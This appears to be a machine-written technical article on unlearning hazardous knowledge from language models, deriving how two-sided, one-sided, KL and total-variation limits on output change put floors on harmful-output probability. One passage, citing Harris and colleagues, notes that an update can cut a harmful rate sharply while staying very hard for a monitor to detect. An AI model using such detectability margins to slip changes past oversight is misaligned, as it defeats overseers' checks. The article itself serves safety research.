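# How limits on a model's divergence constrain the unlearning of hazardous knowledge

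## Unlearning, harmful-output probability and divergence

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it stops producing, or stops depending on, a chosen part of what it learned. One use is to make hazardous knowledge, such as how to synthesise a nerve agent, hard to extract from a language model. Developers who attempt this usually also want to show that the model behaves as before on everything else. One way is to guarantee that the update changed the model's output probabilities only slightly, but this guarantee can conflict with the unlearning.

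Suppose a model responds to one dangerous question with usable instructions 20% of the time. Its developer runs an unlearning procedure and then proves that no output's probability rose or fell by more than 10% of its old value. If the proof is sound, the updated model still gives the instructions between 18% and 22% of the time, so the unlearning has barely worked. A user who asked ten times had an 89% chance of getting the instructions at least once before the update, and still has at least an 86% chance after it.

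Whether a real guarantee has this effect depends on what "only slightly" means, and that takes some definitions.

### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on the text so far. The course text *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model informally as exactly this collection of next-symbol distributions, with an end-of-text symbol among the options. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a complete response. If a response consists of two tokens and the end symbol, and the model gives these probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole response has probability 0.2. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) starts from the other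 end and defines the model directly as a distribution over complete strings, which is the more convenient view here. (Some collections of next-token distributions leak probability to text that never ends. A maximum response length removes the problem.)

Unlearning or other fine-tuning turns the original model, P, into the updated model, Q. The hazard-free model, R, is one whose training data never contained the hazardous material. R is often hypothetical, because producing it would require training from scratch. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, uses the same three models and defines the task as bringing Q as close as possible to R. Proofs that a procedure brings Q close to R are called certified unlearning.

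For a given prompt, the harmful set H contains every response that counts as harmful. The harmful-output probability is the chance that one sampled response falls in H, which is p = P(H) for the original model and ε = Q(H) for the updated one. H may contain an enormous number of responses, since the same instructions can be worded in countless ways, and each wording may be very improbable even when p is 0.2. The mathematics takes H as given, but in practice human graders or a classifier decide what belongs in it, and they make mistakes.

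### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe the goal of unlearning as a system that no longer shows the knowledge or behaviour in a "forget" corpus but performs the same as before on unrelated tasks.

Research on unlearning grew out of data privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked how to remove one person's records from a trained model without retraining it. The target there is a list of identifiable records, and the natural standard for success is a model retrained without them. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish this removal of training data from the suppression of outputs, and argue that neither guarantees the other. In their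 example, a model that never saw a particular phone number may still generate it from what it learned about phone numbers in general. Conversely, a model can stop producing information that its parameters still encode.

The gap is wider for hazardous knowledge because no list of records defines what to delete. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may reconstruct a deleted synthesis route from the benign chemistry it retains, and for this reason they consider privacy deletion the more workable application. Harmful-output probability measures only suppression, so a model can have a low ε under ordinary prompting and still hold knowledge that a determined user could recover. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes current methods for hazardous knowledge as sometimes shallow or recoverable.

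The second half of the goal, leaving everything else alone, is hard to meet and hard to check. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) built 100 small forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten topics, ran three unlearning algorithms on two open models, and measured the change in perplexity (roughly, how improbable the model finds each token of a text). Gradient ascent, which reverses the training objective on the forget set, raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on average 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics. The ordering held for the other two algorithms, but they did far less damage, raising perplexity at most 1.65-fold even on the forget set. Wikipedia passages are a mild stand-in for weapons knowledge, and gradient ascent is a crude method with nothing to protect other text.

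Unlearning can have side effects that nobody would think to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) lists several for an unlearned model, which more often left blanks for the user to fill in, restated the question without answering it, or gave wrong years. Benchmarks catch only what their designers included. A limit on how far output probabilities can change is attractive because it covers every response, but it also restricts how much unlearning can change the harmful ones.

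### Harmful probability at most ε

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, give a formulation that puts both halves of the goal in one line. For any query x and any item k of the knowledge to be unlearned, they require

Pr[response reveals k | x; updated model] ≤ ε, with C(updated model) ≈ C(original model),

where C stands for overall capability apart from the unlearned knowledge. Their ε is a ceiling that someone chooses in advance, whereas the ε defined above is the probability that the updated model actually has. The requirement is that the second does not exceed the first.

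The ceiling must hold for any query, including indirect questions, which reach a fact without naming its subject. Kim and colleagues tested such questions on TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. RMU, a well-known fine-tuning method, reduced leakage on them by only 6.7% relative to the original model. Their own system, which checks a draft response and rewrites it when it finds a leak, reduced it by 69.2%. The ceiling also applies to each item separately. If H is the set of responses that reveal any of n items, the probability of H is guaranteed only to be at most nε, because the separate probabilities may add up.

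This formulation doesn't force a conflict, because capability is a score, and two models can have the same score while giving very different answers to a question about nerve agents. A conflict arises when a developer instead requires the models to assign about the same probability to every response, including responses to hazardous prompts.

### WMDP as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Many papers on unlearning report accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark instead of p or ε. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released it as several thousand four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The topics were chosen to be near or leading up to dangerous information so that the questions could be published. The paper's unlearning method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the biology questions from 65.5%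 to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security fell sharply.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test unlearning methods, and again finds a trade-off with general ability. Models that haven't undergone unlearning now score high. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 78% to 86% on the biology questions for four open models, compared with the expert baseline of 60.5% in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Part of such scores comes from guessable questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found 405 biology questions, nearly a third of the set, that three models all answered correctly from the answer options alone.

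A more important weakness here is that WMDP accuracy does not estimate ε. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives chemistry scores of 58.6% to 78.2%, but warns that picking one of four options does not establish whether a model would provide hazardous help in conversation. The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cut one model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, while accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%.

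### Three ways to measure the change

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For example, a hazardous prompt might have three possible responses, and an update might cut the probability of the harmful one from 20% to 2%.

| Response | Original model, P | Updated model, Q | Q / P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| General safety information | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
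| Usable instructions (harmful) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences: ½(0.28 + 0.10 + 0.18) = 0.28. It equals the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any set of responses, which here is the gap on refusals. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) leaves out the half, which would give 0.56, so published values need checking for which definition they use.

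**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is an average log-ratio. KL(Q‖P) averages ln(Q/P) over the updated model's responses:

KL(Q‖P) = 0.78 ln 1.56 + 0.20 ln 0.67 + 0.02 ln 0.10 ≈ 0.35 − 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.22.

KL(P‖Q) averages ln(P/Q) over the original model's responses, which gives −0.22 + 0.12 + 0.46 = 0.36. Swapping P and Q changes the result, and "forward" refers to different orders in different papers, so writing KL(P‖Q) or KL(Q‖P) is safer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

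**Maximum divergence** is the largest log-ratio rather than the average. D∞(Q‖P) is ln 1.56 ≈ 0.44, from the refusals, whose probability grew by the largest factor. D∞(P‖Q) is ln(0.20/0.02) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30, from the harmful response, whose probability shrank by the largest factor. Since an average cannot exceed a maximum, KL divergence is never larger than the maximum divergence with P and Q in the same order.

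A guarantee that D∞(Q‖P) is at most a log-ratio limit k means no response became more than e^k times as likely. The same limit on D∞(P‖Q) means no response became less likely by more than that factor. A one-sided limit restricts only increases or only decreases, while a two-sided limit restricts both. The developer's 10% promise was two-sided, with a limit of ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095 on increases and ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 on decreases. The update in the table needs a limit of 2.30 on decreases, about 22 times the promised one.

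### Grouping responses into harmful and not harmful

Real models have too many possible responses to list, but studying suppression requires only two groups, H and everything else. By the data-processing inequality, grouping outcomes cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so it cannot increase their divergence. Any limit on the divergence between the full distributions therefore also holds for the grouped ones. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the inequality for a family of divergences that includes KL and maximum divergence, and it also holds for total variation. In the example, merging the two harmless responses gives them a combined probability of 0.80 in the original model and 0.98 in the updated one, while H has 0.20 and 0.02.

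| Measure | Three responses | Harmful / not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| D∞(Q‖P) | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| D∞(P‖Q) | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Most of the values fall because the merged group combines a rise in refusals with a decline in general safety information, and these changes partly cancel. D∞(P‖Q) does not change because the harmful response determines it and was already in its own group. For maximum divergence, van Erven and Harremoës show that the largest ratio over sets of responses equals the largest ratio over single responses. A limit on every individual response therefore applies equally to H, however many wordings H contains.

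Given p and ε, the inequality puts a lower bound on how much the model's full output distribution changed on that prompt, but no upper bound. For example, an update could leave the harmful response at 0.20 but swap the probabilities of refusals and general information, to 0.30 and 0.50. The grouped divergence would then be zero on every measure, although the total variation across all three kinds of response would be 0.20.

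## How a two-sided limit on output probabilities caps suppression

For a given prompt x, a two-sided limit keeps the updated probability of every response y within a factor of e^k of its original probability:

e^(−k) · P(y|x) ≤ Q(y|x) ≤ e^k · P(y|x).

Adding this up over all the responses in H gives

e^(−k) · p ≤ Q(H) ≤ e^k · p.

The right half makes the guarantee attractive for safety because harmful output can become at most e^k times as likely. The left half limits suppression. Whatever method the developer uses, the probability of harmful output cannot fall below e^(−k) · p, so it can never reach zero.

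To get from p down to ε, the developer needs a k of at least ln(p/ε).

| Original p | Target ε | Reduction | Least k | A one-in-a-million response may rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2-fold | 0.69 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 10-fold | 2.30 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 100-fold | 4.61 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 2,000-fold | 7.60 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100-fold | 4.61 | 1 in 10,000 |
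| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 9,000-fold | 9.10 | 1 in 111 |

Cutting a harmful answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.0001 requires a limit k of at least ln 2,000, about 7.6. The same k allows any other response to become up to 2,000 times more likely, including a different harmful answer or an odd behaviour that nobody thought to test for. A developer who sets k high enough for serious unlearning therefore loses most of the protection the limit was meant to provide.

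Published safety results give an idea of how large k must be for real updates. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) studied safety fine-tuning, which, like unlearning, aims to make harmful responses rarer. They sampled eight responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, for each of 200 harmful prompts and had another language model judge them. Their fine-tuning method lowered the share of unsafe responses from 15.44% to 9.94%, which needs a k of at least ln(15.44/9.94) ≈ 0.44. They also compared training stages of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. On one benchmark, the unsafe rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.9% for the final instruction-following version, a reduction that would need a k of at least 2.30.

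These are averages over prompts, but the calculation still works because a floor that holds on every prompt also holds for the average. Prompts on which the rate fell more steeply than average needed a larger k. The OLMo figure is only illustrative, because the audit used one response per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token, and so did not measure sampling probabilities. The measured rate also depends on the judge. In a separate check, the base model's unsafe rate ranged from 28% to 50% across three judges.

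Latif and colleagues derive a similar restriction from limiting how far the weights move. If the unsafe rate can change by at most a constant times that distance, then limiting the distance limits how far the rate can fall as much as how far it can rise. They stress that this is not a safety certificate, and they did not estimate the constant.

### When the harmless responses set the floor

The upper half of the two-sided limit also restricts suppression, because probabilities must add up to one. Any probability that leaves H has to go to the harmless responses, and these can grow only by a factor of e^k. Together they start at 1 − p, so they can reach at most e^k(1 − p), and the rest stays in H:

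Q(H) ≥ 1 − e^k(1 − p).

If a model gives harmful answers 90% of the time and k = 1, the probability of a harmful answer cannot fall below about 0.73. Harmless answers start with a total probability of 0.1, which can grow only to 0.1e ≈ 0.27, and harmful answers make up the rest. The limit on decreases alone would allow a fall to 0.9/e ≈ 0.33.

The larger of the two floors applies. Setting them equal shows that the limit on increases, which caps the probability of harmless responses, sets the larger floor only if p is above one half and k is below ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for p = 0.9. At that k both floors equal 1 − p. The limit on increases therefore matters for modest improvements to a model that usually complies. For example, going from 0.9 to 0.5 takes a k of ln 5 ≈ 1.61, whereas the limit on decreases alone would require only 0.59. For any target below 1 − p, the limit on decreases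 is stricter, which gives the 9.10 in the last row of the table.

No higher floor is possible without further assumptions, because an update can reach the larger floor while keeping every response within the limit. The update multiplies every harmful response's probability by one factor and every harmless response's probability by another, with the factors chosen so that Q(H) equals the larger floor. This does not show that a training procedure can find such an update.

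### Limiting only increases or only decreases

Cutting the total probability of harmful responses from 0.2 to 0.0001 makes them 2,000 times less likely. If the probability of every harmful response falls by that factor and the probabilities of harmless ones rise in proportion, each harmless response becomes only 0.9999/0.8 ≈ 1.25 times as likely. The two-sided limit must still allow 2,000-fold increases, but only because it uses the same number to bound increases and decreases.

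If the developer limits only increases in probability, so that D∞(Q‖P) ≤ k, the floor e^(−k) · p no longer applies and only the floor 1 − e^k(1 − p) remains. This floor falls to zero when k reaches −ln(1 − p), which is 0.01 for p = 0.01, 0.22 for p = 0.2 and 2.30 for p = 0.9. At or above that value of k, complete suppression is possible in theory. For example, the developer could sample from the original model, discard any harmful response and sample again until the response is harmless. This makes each harmless response 1/(1 − p) times as likely as before, or 1.25 times for p = 0.2. The method requires a filter that recognises every member of H, which no real filter does.

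A limit on increases still stops the update from making any response much more likely, including harmful responses outside the topic being unlearned. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use such a limit to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. They require that no output be more than 2^k times as likely as under a "safe" model trained without the protected work. (They use base-2 logarithms, so one unit of their k is 0.69 nats, and their reference is the safe model instead of the original.) By the same summation as above, they conclude that the probability of any set of outputs, such as everything substantially similar to a particular poem, is at most 2^k times its probability under the safe model. Their condition allows a model to never produce the poem.

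If the developer limits only decreases in probability, so that D∞(P‖Q) ≤ k, the floor of e^(−k) · p on harmful output remains, however large k is, but most of the safety benefit is lost. The total probability of harmless responses can fall to e^(−k)(1 − p), so with k = 1 the probability of harmful output can rise from 0.2 to 0.71. The probability of an individual response can grow by any factor. A developer might still want such a limit as evidence that the model hasn't lost answers it used to give, but on a question about nerve agents, those include the harmful answers it should lose.

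### Slack

A guarantee can also leave a small amount of probability uncovered. This idea comes from differential privacy, a framework for publishing results computed from a database while hiding whether any particular person's record is in it. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) defines the strict version of the framework by maximum divergence, and the relaxed version by a variant that subtracts δ before taking the ratio. The variant is the largest value of ln((P(S) − δ)/Q(S)) over all sets of outputs S whose original probability is at least δ. If it may not exceed k, then taking S to be H gives

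Q(H) ≥ e^(−k)(p − δ).

Total removal is possible only where p ≤ δ. If p = 0.2 and k = 1, a slack of δ = 0.01 lowers the floor only from 0.074 to 0.070. Lowering it to 0.0001 with the same k would take a slack of 0.1997, almost all of p. The update could also use that much slack to delete good safety advice that makes up about a fifth of the model's output. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* recommends a very small δ but accepts that a fairly large k can still give meaningful privacy.

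A small slack δ helps on prompts where harmful output is already rare. With δ = 0.001, the limit allows an update to remove harmful output completely on any prompt where the original model produced it at most once in 1,000 samples.

The slack applies to a set of responses as a whole, which limits suppression more than a separate slack for each response would. Suppose H consists of 1,000 wordings, each with probability 0.0002, for a total of 0.2. If each response had its own slack of 0.001, the update could erase all 1,000, because each one's probability is below the slack. When the slack applies to H as a whole, it is subtracted only once, so a probability of at least e^(−k) × (0.2 − 0.001) = e^(−k) × 0.199 must remain. The two versions are equivalent when there is no slack, but when there is, checking the limit only response by response proves very little about H.

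### Total variation caps the absolute change

A limit t on total variation means that no set of responses changes its probability by more than t, up or down. For H this gives

Q(H) ≥ p − t,

or zero if t is larger than p. The limit restricts the difference between the old and new probabilities, where k restricts their ratio. With t = 0.05, harmful output can fall from 0.2 only to 0.15. But where it starts at 0.001 it can vanish, which no finite two-sided k would permit without slack.

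However, the same limit also lets rare outputs become much more likely. The probability of a harmful output can rise from 0.001 to 0.051, or 51-fold. This is a serious gap because a user can ask the same question many times. Someone who samples 100 responses has about a 10% chance of getting at least one harmful response when the probability is 0.001, and over a 99% chance when it is 0.051.

A total-variation limit is a special case of a limit with slack. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) uses the hockey-stick divergence, which is the largest value of P(S) − γQ(S) over all sets S, with γ at least 1. A limit with slack requires this divergence to be at most δ when γ = e^k. If k = 0, then γ = 1 and the requirement is a total-variation limit of δ. A developer who guarantees a total variation of at most 0.05 therefore allows no change in ratio, apart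 from a slack of 0.05.

Limits on KL divergence also cap the absolute change in the unsafe rate, though less directly. Latif and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on total variation, to show that if the average divergence is κ, the rate can change by at most √(κ/2).

### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of a randomised procedure's results can differ between any two databases that differ in one record. The limit holds whichever database is compared against the other, so it restricts both increases and decreases in a result's probability. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes the guarantee as a promise to people that allowing the use of their data will not affect them, "adversely or otherwise". A two-sided limit is sensible when one person's record should make almost no difference, but unlearning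 is supposed to make a large difference in one direction.

Researchers often explain differential privacy through a guessing game, which also shows why suppressing harmful responses conflicts with keeping the updated model close to the original. An observer sees one response and guesses which of the two models produced it. The observer guesses the original if the response is harmful and the updated model otherwise. This guess is wrong with probability 1 − p when the response came from the original, and with probability Q(H) when it came from the updated model.

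*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that under differential privacy the two errors cannot both be small: e^k times either error, plus the other, must be at least 1 − δ. Putting in 1 − p and Q(H) gives both floors at once, with slack included:

Q(H) ≥ max{0, 1 − δ − e^k(1 − p), e^(−k)(p − δ)}.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the same expression in terms of the observer's two errors and states that a procedure is differentially private exactly when no guessing rule can achieve errors below it. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) presents it as a curve made of straight segments, with the achievable errors on or above it.

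Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of a harmful response to a prompt from 0.9 to 0.0001. An observer who attributes harmful responses to the original model and all others to the unlearned model will be wrong with probability 0.1 when the original responds and 0.0001 when the unlearned model does, so a single response is usually enough to identify the model. Any guarantee that the two models are hard to tell apart on that prompt therefore rules out this update.

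The mathematics of differential privacy carries over to the output limits above, but those limits compare the responses of two particular models, whereas differential privacy, applied to training, compares the distributions of models that a training procedure could yield. Vyas and colleagues point out that a network whose weights encode its entire training set violates differential privacy completely, yet could still satisfy a limit on outputs if it never produces the protected material.

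Certified unlearning is closer to the privacy version. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) sets upper and lower limits on the ratio between the probability that the removal procedure yields a model in a given set and the probability that retraining without the deleted example does. It also defines a relaxed form with slack. Because the comparison is with retraining, the certificate doesn't keep the updated model near the original, so it creates no floor of the kind derived here. It doesn't require any suppression either. Guo and colleagues note that if the original training was differentially private, leaving the model untouched already counts as certified removal.

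### Which guarantees conflict with suppression

The table gives the lowest harmful-output probability that each guarantee permits when k = 0.25, δ = 0.01 and the total-variation limit is 0.05.

| Guarantee, relative to the original model | p = 0.001 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided limit | 0.00078 | 0.156 | 0.872 |
| Limit on increases only | 0 | 0 | 0.872 |
| Limit on decreases only | 0.00078 | 0.156 | 0.701 |
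| Two-sided limit with slack | 0 | 0.148 | 0.862 |
| Total-variation limit | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Without slack, a limit on decreases rules out complete suppression for every p above zero, and it allows a cut from p to ε only if k is at least ln(p/ε). At the floor of 0.00078, the model would still give about 780 harmful answers if users asked the question a million times, compared with 1,000 before the update.

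The other guarantees rule out complete suppression only when harmful output is common enough to begin with. The threshold is 1 − e^(−k), or 0.22 here, for a limit on increases, δ for a two-sided limit with slack, and the limit itself for total variation. If a developer wants a single guarantee that covers hazardous prompts, a limit on increases is the best candidate in the table, provided p is not too high.

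All five guarantees assume that the model should stay close to its original behaviour on the hazardous prompt, which a developer need not accept. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) aims to make the outputs in the forget set less probable while distorting outputs on a retain set as little as possible, so it doesn't require closeness on the material being suppressed. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) defines a similar separation for training data, requiring the edited data to have at least a certain KL divergence from an unwanted distribution and at most a certain KL divergence from a wanted one. Both conditions can hold if the two distributions differ enough. If the distributions are identical, both can hold only if the required minimum divergence is no greater than the permitted maximum.

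## The least divergence needed to cut harmful output from p to ε

A limit on the largest log-ratio restricts suppression severely because it applies to every response, including the harmful ones. Developers more often limit KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty on KL(Q‖P) as one of the most widely used ways to keep a fine-tuned model close to its starting point. An average can stay small even when a few responses become thousands of times less likely, so a KL limit may allow unlearning that a limit on the maximum would prevent. How much it allows depends on p and on which model's responses are averaged.

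### Deriving the two minima

Both minima come from grouping responses into harmful and not harmful, which cannot increase the divergence. For KL divergence, this follows from the log-sum inequality, which Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, state for any non-negative numbers a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …:

Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ (Σ aᵢ) · ln(Σ aᵢ / Σ bᵢ).

The two sides are equal exactly when the ratio aᵢ/bᵢ is the same for every i.

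Let the a's be the updated model's probabilities for the harmful responses, and the b's the original model's. The a's add up to ε and the b's to p, so the harmful responses contribute at least ε ln(ε/p) to KL(Q‖P). By the same argument, the harmless responses contribute at least (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − p)). Together,

KL(Q‖P) ≥ ε ln(ε/p) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − p)).

Exchanging the roles of the two models gives

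KL(P‖Q) ≥ p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

The table compares these minima with the smallest two-sided log-ratio limit k that would allow the same reduction.

| Original p | Target ε | Least KL(Q‖P) | Least KL(P‖Q) | Least k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.222 | 1.34 | 7.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0100 | 0.082 | 9.21 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 6.91 | 9.19 | 9.21 |

In the first row, KL(Q‖P) can be as low as 0.222 nats even though harmful responses become 2,000 times less likely. This is because KL(Q‖P) averages over the updated model's responses, and only one in 10,000 of those is harmful. The harmful responses contribute 0.0001 × ln(0.0005), or about −0.0008. The harmless responses contribute about 0.223, because their total probability has to grow from 0.8 to 0.9999. As ε goes to zero, the harmful term disappears and the minimum tends to −ln(1 − p). When p = 0.2, removing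 harmful output completely therefore requires a divergence of at least 0.223 nats, barely more than reducing it to 0.0001 does.

The required KL(P‖Q) has no such ceiling. KL(P‖Q) is an average over the original model's responses, so harmful ones keep their original weight p, here 20%, however rare they become in the updated model. Each further tenfold reduction in ε adds about p ln 10 nats, or 0.46 for p = 0.2 and 0.023 for p = 0.01. Cutting harmful output from 20% to one in a billion responses requires at least 3.64 nats, and removing it completely makes KL(P‖Q) infinite.

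A limit on KL(Q‖P) rules out complete suppression only if it is below −ln(1 − p). This threshold is low for most hazardous prompts, but high if the original model almost always complies. With p = 0.999, the total probability of harmless responses has to grow 1,000-fold, from 0.001 to 1, so complete suppression requires a divergence of at least ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

Harris and colleagues relate KL(Q‖P) to the number of responses a monitor needs to detect that the original model has been replaced. Suppose the monitor sees responses one at a time, and its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Any test that is certain to detect the replacement eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/KL(Q‖P) responses on average. For α = 0.01 and repeated use of the same hazardous prompt, the minimum divergence in the first row corresponds to about 21 responses, and the one in the second row to about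 459. An update can therefore reduce a 1% risk by a factor of 10,000 and still be very hard to detect from the model's responses.

### The update that reaches both minima

The condition for equality in the log-sum inequality also shows how to reach the minimum. All harmful responses must change by one common factor and all harmless responses by another. Since the harmful responses must end up with a total probability of ε, the factors can only be

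- ε/p for every harmful response, and
- (1 − ε)/(1 − p) for every harmless one.

Swapping P and Q leaves the condition unchanged, so the same update attains both minima. For p = 0.2 and ε = 0.0001, it makes harmful responses 2,000 times less likely and harmless ones 1.25 times more likely, as in the previous section. The harmless responses keep their relative probabilities, so advice that was three times as likely as a refusal before the update remains so afterward.

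The update in the first section's three-response example changed the relative probabilities of the harmless responses, making refusals more likely and general safety information less likely. The update with the least divergence for the same ε would have raised both, refusals from 0.50 to 0.61 and safety information from 0.30 to 0.37. KL(Q‖P) would have been 0.15 nats instead of 0.22, and KL(P‖Q) would have been 0.30 nats instead of 0.36.

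Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied a general version of this problem. Given a distribution P and a convex set of distributions, he calls the member Q of the set with the smallest KL(Q‖P) the I-projection of P onto the set. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.) If the set consists of all distributions under which some function f has a given average, and the projection has the form

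Q(y) = c · P(y) · exp(t · f(y)),

for some constants c and t, then it is the minimiser. To apply this to unlearning, let f be 1 for harmful responses and 0 for harmless ones, so that its average is the harmful-output probability, and require that average to be ε. Harmless responses then change by the factor c = (1 − ε)/(1 − p) and harmful ones by c · e^t = ε/p, which is the update above. The number t is the change in the log-odds of a harmful response, about −7.82 in the first case.

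When ε = 0, the projection is the original model conditioned on the response being harmless. Rejection sampling, the discard-and-resample method from the previous section, produces the same distribution. It needs 1/(1 − p) drafts on average, which is 1.25 for p = 0.2 and 1,000 for p = 0.999. The minimum KL(Q‖P) is therefore the logarithm of this average.

Rejection sampling can also reach a target above zero by accepting every harmless draft and each harmful one with probability a. The probability of harmful output then becomes ap/(ap + 1 − p). Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.0001 takes a = 0.0004, or accepting one harmful draft in 2,500. A filter that missed harmful drafts at random at that rate, and never rejected a harmless one, would therefore reach the target with the smallest possible KL divergence.

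Harris and colleagues give the standard objective for fine-tuning with a KL penalty as the average reward minus β times KL(Q‖P), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Its exact optimum multiplies each original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If harmful responses get a reward of −1 and all others get 0, the optimum is again the two-factor update, which divides the odds of a harmful response by e^(1/β). A β of about 0.128 reduces p from 0.2 to 0.0001. For a prompt with p = 0.01, the same β would reduce p to about 0.000004.

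Training only approximates this optimum. Harris and colleagues point out that the rescaling factor is generally intractable because there are so many possible responses, so developers use approximate reinforcement learning methods. The reward also has to separate harmful from harmless responses correctly, and any harmless response it penalises by mistake becomes rarer too.

### Why real updates cost more

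An update that reaches the same ε in any other way costs more, and Csiszár's geometry shows where the extra cost comes from. Write Q* for the cheapest update. When the set is defined by a fixed average, as here, he proves an identity that resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in the place of squared distance:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q*‖P) + KL(Q‖Q*).

The first term on the right is the minimum divergence, and the second is the excess. Because Q and Q* have the same total probability of harm, the excess splits into two parts. The first is ε times the KL divergence between the updated and original models, with both restricted to harmful responses. The second is (1 − ε) times the same divergence, with both restricted to harmless responses. If ε is 0.0001, the second part has almost all the weight, so the excess comes mainly from changes in the relative probabilities of harmless responses.

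Teaching the model to refuse can change the relative probabilities of its harmless responses, which raises the divergence above the minimum. Suppose fine-tuning moves the probability it removes from harmful responses to a single refusal with fixed wording, to which the original model gave a probability of 0.000001. All other harmless responses keep their original probabilities. If p = 0.2 and ε = 0.0001, the refusal's probability rises to about 0.2, a roughly 200,000-fold increase. The refusal contributes 0.2 × ln 200,000 ≈ 2.44 nats to KL(Q‖P), bringing the total to about 2.4 nats, compared with the minimum of 0.22.

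The cost depends on how likely the replacement was to begin with.

| Original probability of the replacement | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (all harmless responses, in proportion) | 0.22 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.49 |
| 0.001 | 1.06 | 1.51 |
| 0.000001 | 2.44 | 1.52 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 13.5 | 1.52 |

When the replacement was rare, KL(Q‖P) is roughly p ln(p/r), where r is the replacement's original probability, so the divergence grows without limit as r shrinks. The last row could describe an update that makes the model answer with gibberish. Neither a polite refusal nor gibberish gives the user the instructions, but the gibberish requires over five times as much divergence as the fixed refusal.

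KL(P‖Q) hardly changes down the table because the original model almost never gives the rare replacement. It levels off at p ln(p/ε) ≈ 1.52, since only the harmful responses have become less likely.

The replacement can also be a group of responses whose probabilities all grow by the same factor, in which case r is the group's total probability. If the original model already refused the question 10% of the time, in many different wordings, then increasing all of these in proportion would require a divergence of 0.33 nats, compared with 2.44 for a new standard sentence. Fine-tuning on a single stock refusal loses this advantage. With a lower p, a stock refusal requires less divergence, but still far more than the minimum. For example, cutting harmful output from 0.01 to 0.000001 by replacing it with a refusal that originally had a one-in-a-million probability requires 0.092 nats, about nine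 times the minimum.

Unintended side effects, such as leaving blanks for the user to fill in, also add divergence beyond the minimum, because they change the relative probabilities of harmless responses without making harmful ones less likely. All of these divergences are totals for a complete response, summed over its tokens, and may be spread unevenly among them.

### Small changes and restricted updates

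For small changes, the minima in both directions are approximately

(p − ε)² / (2p(1 − p)).

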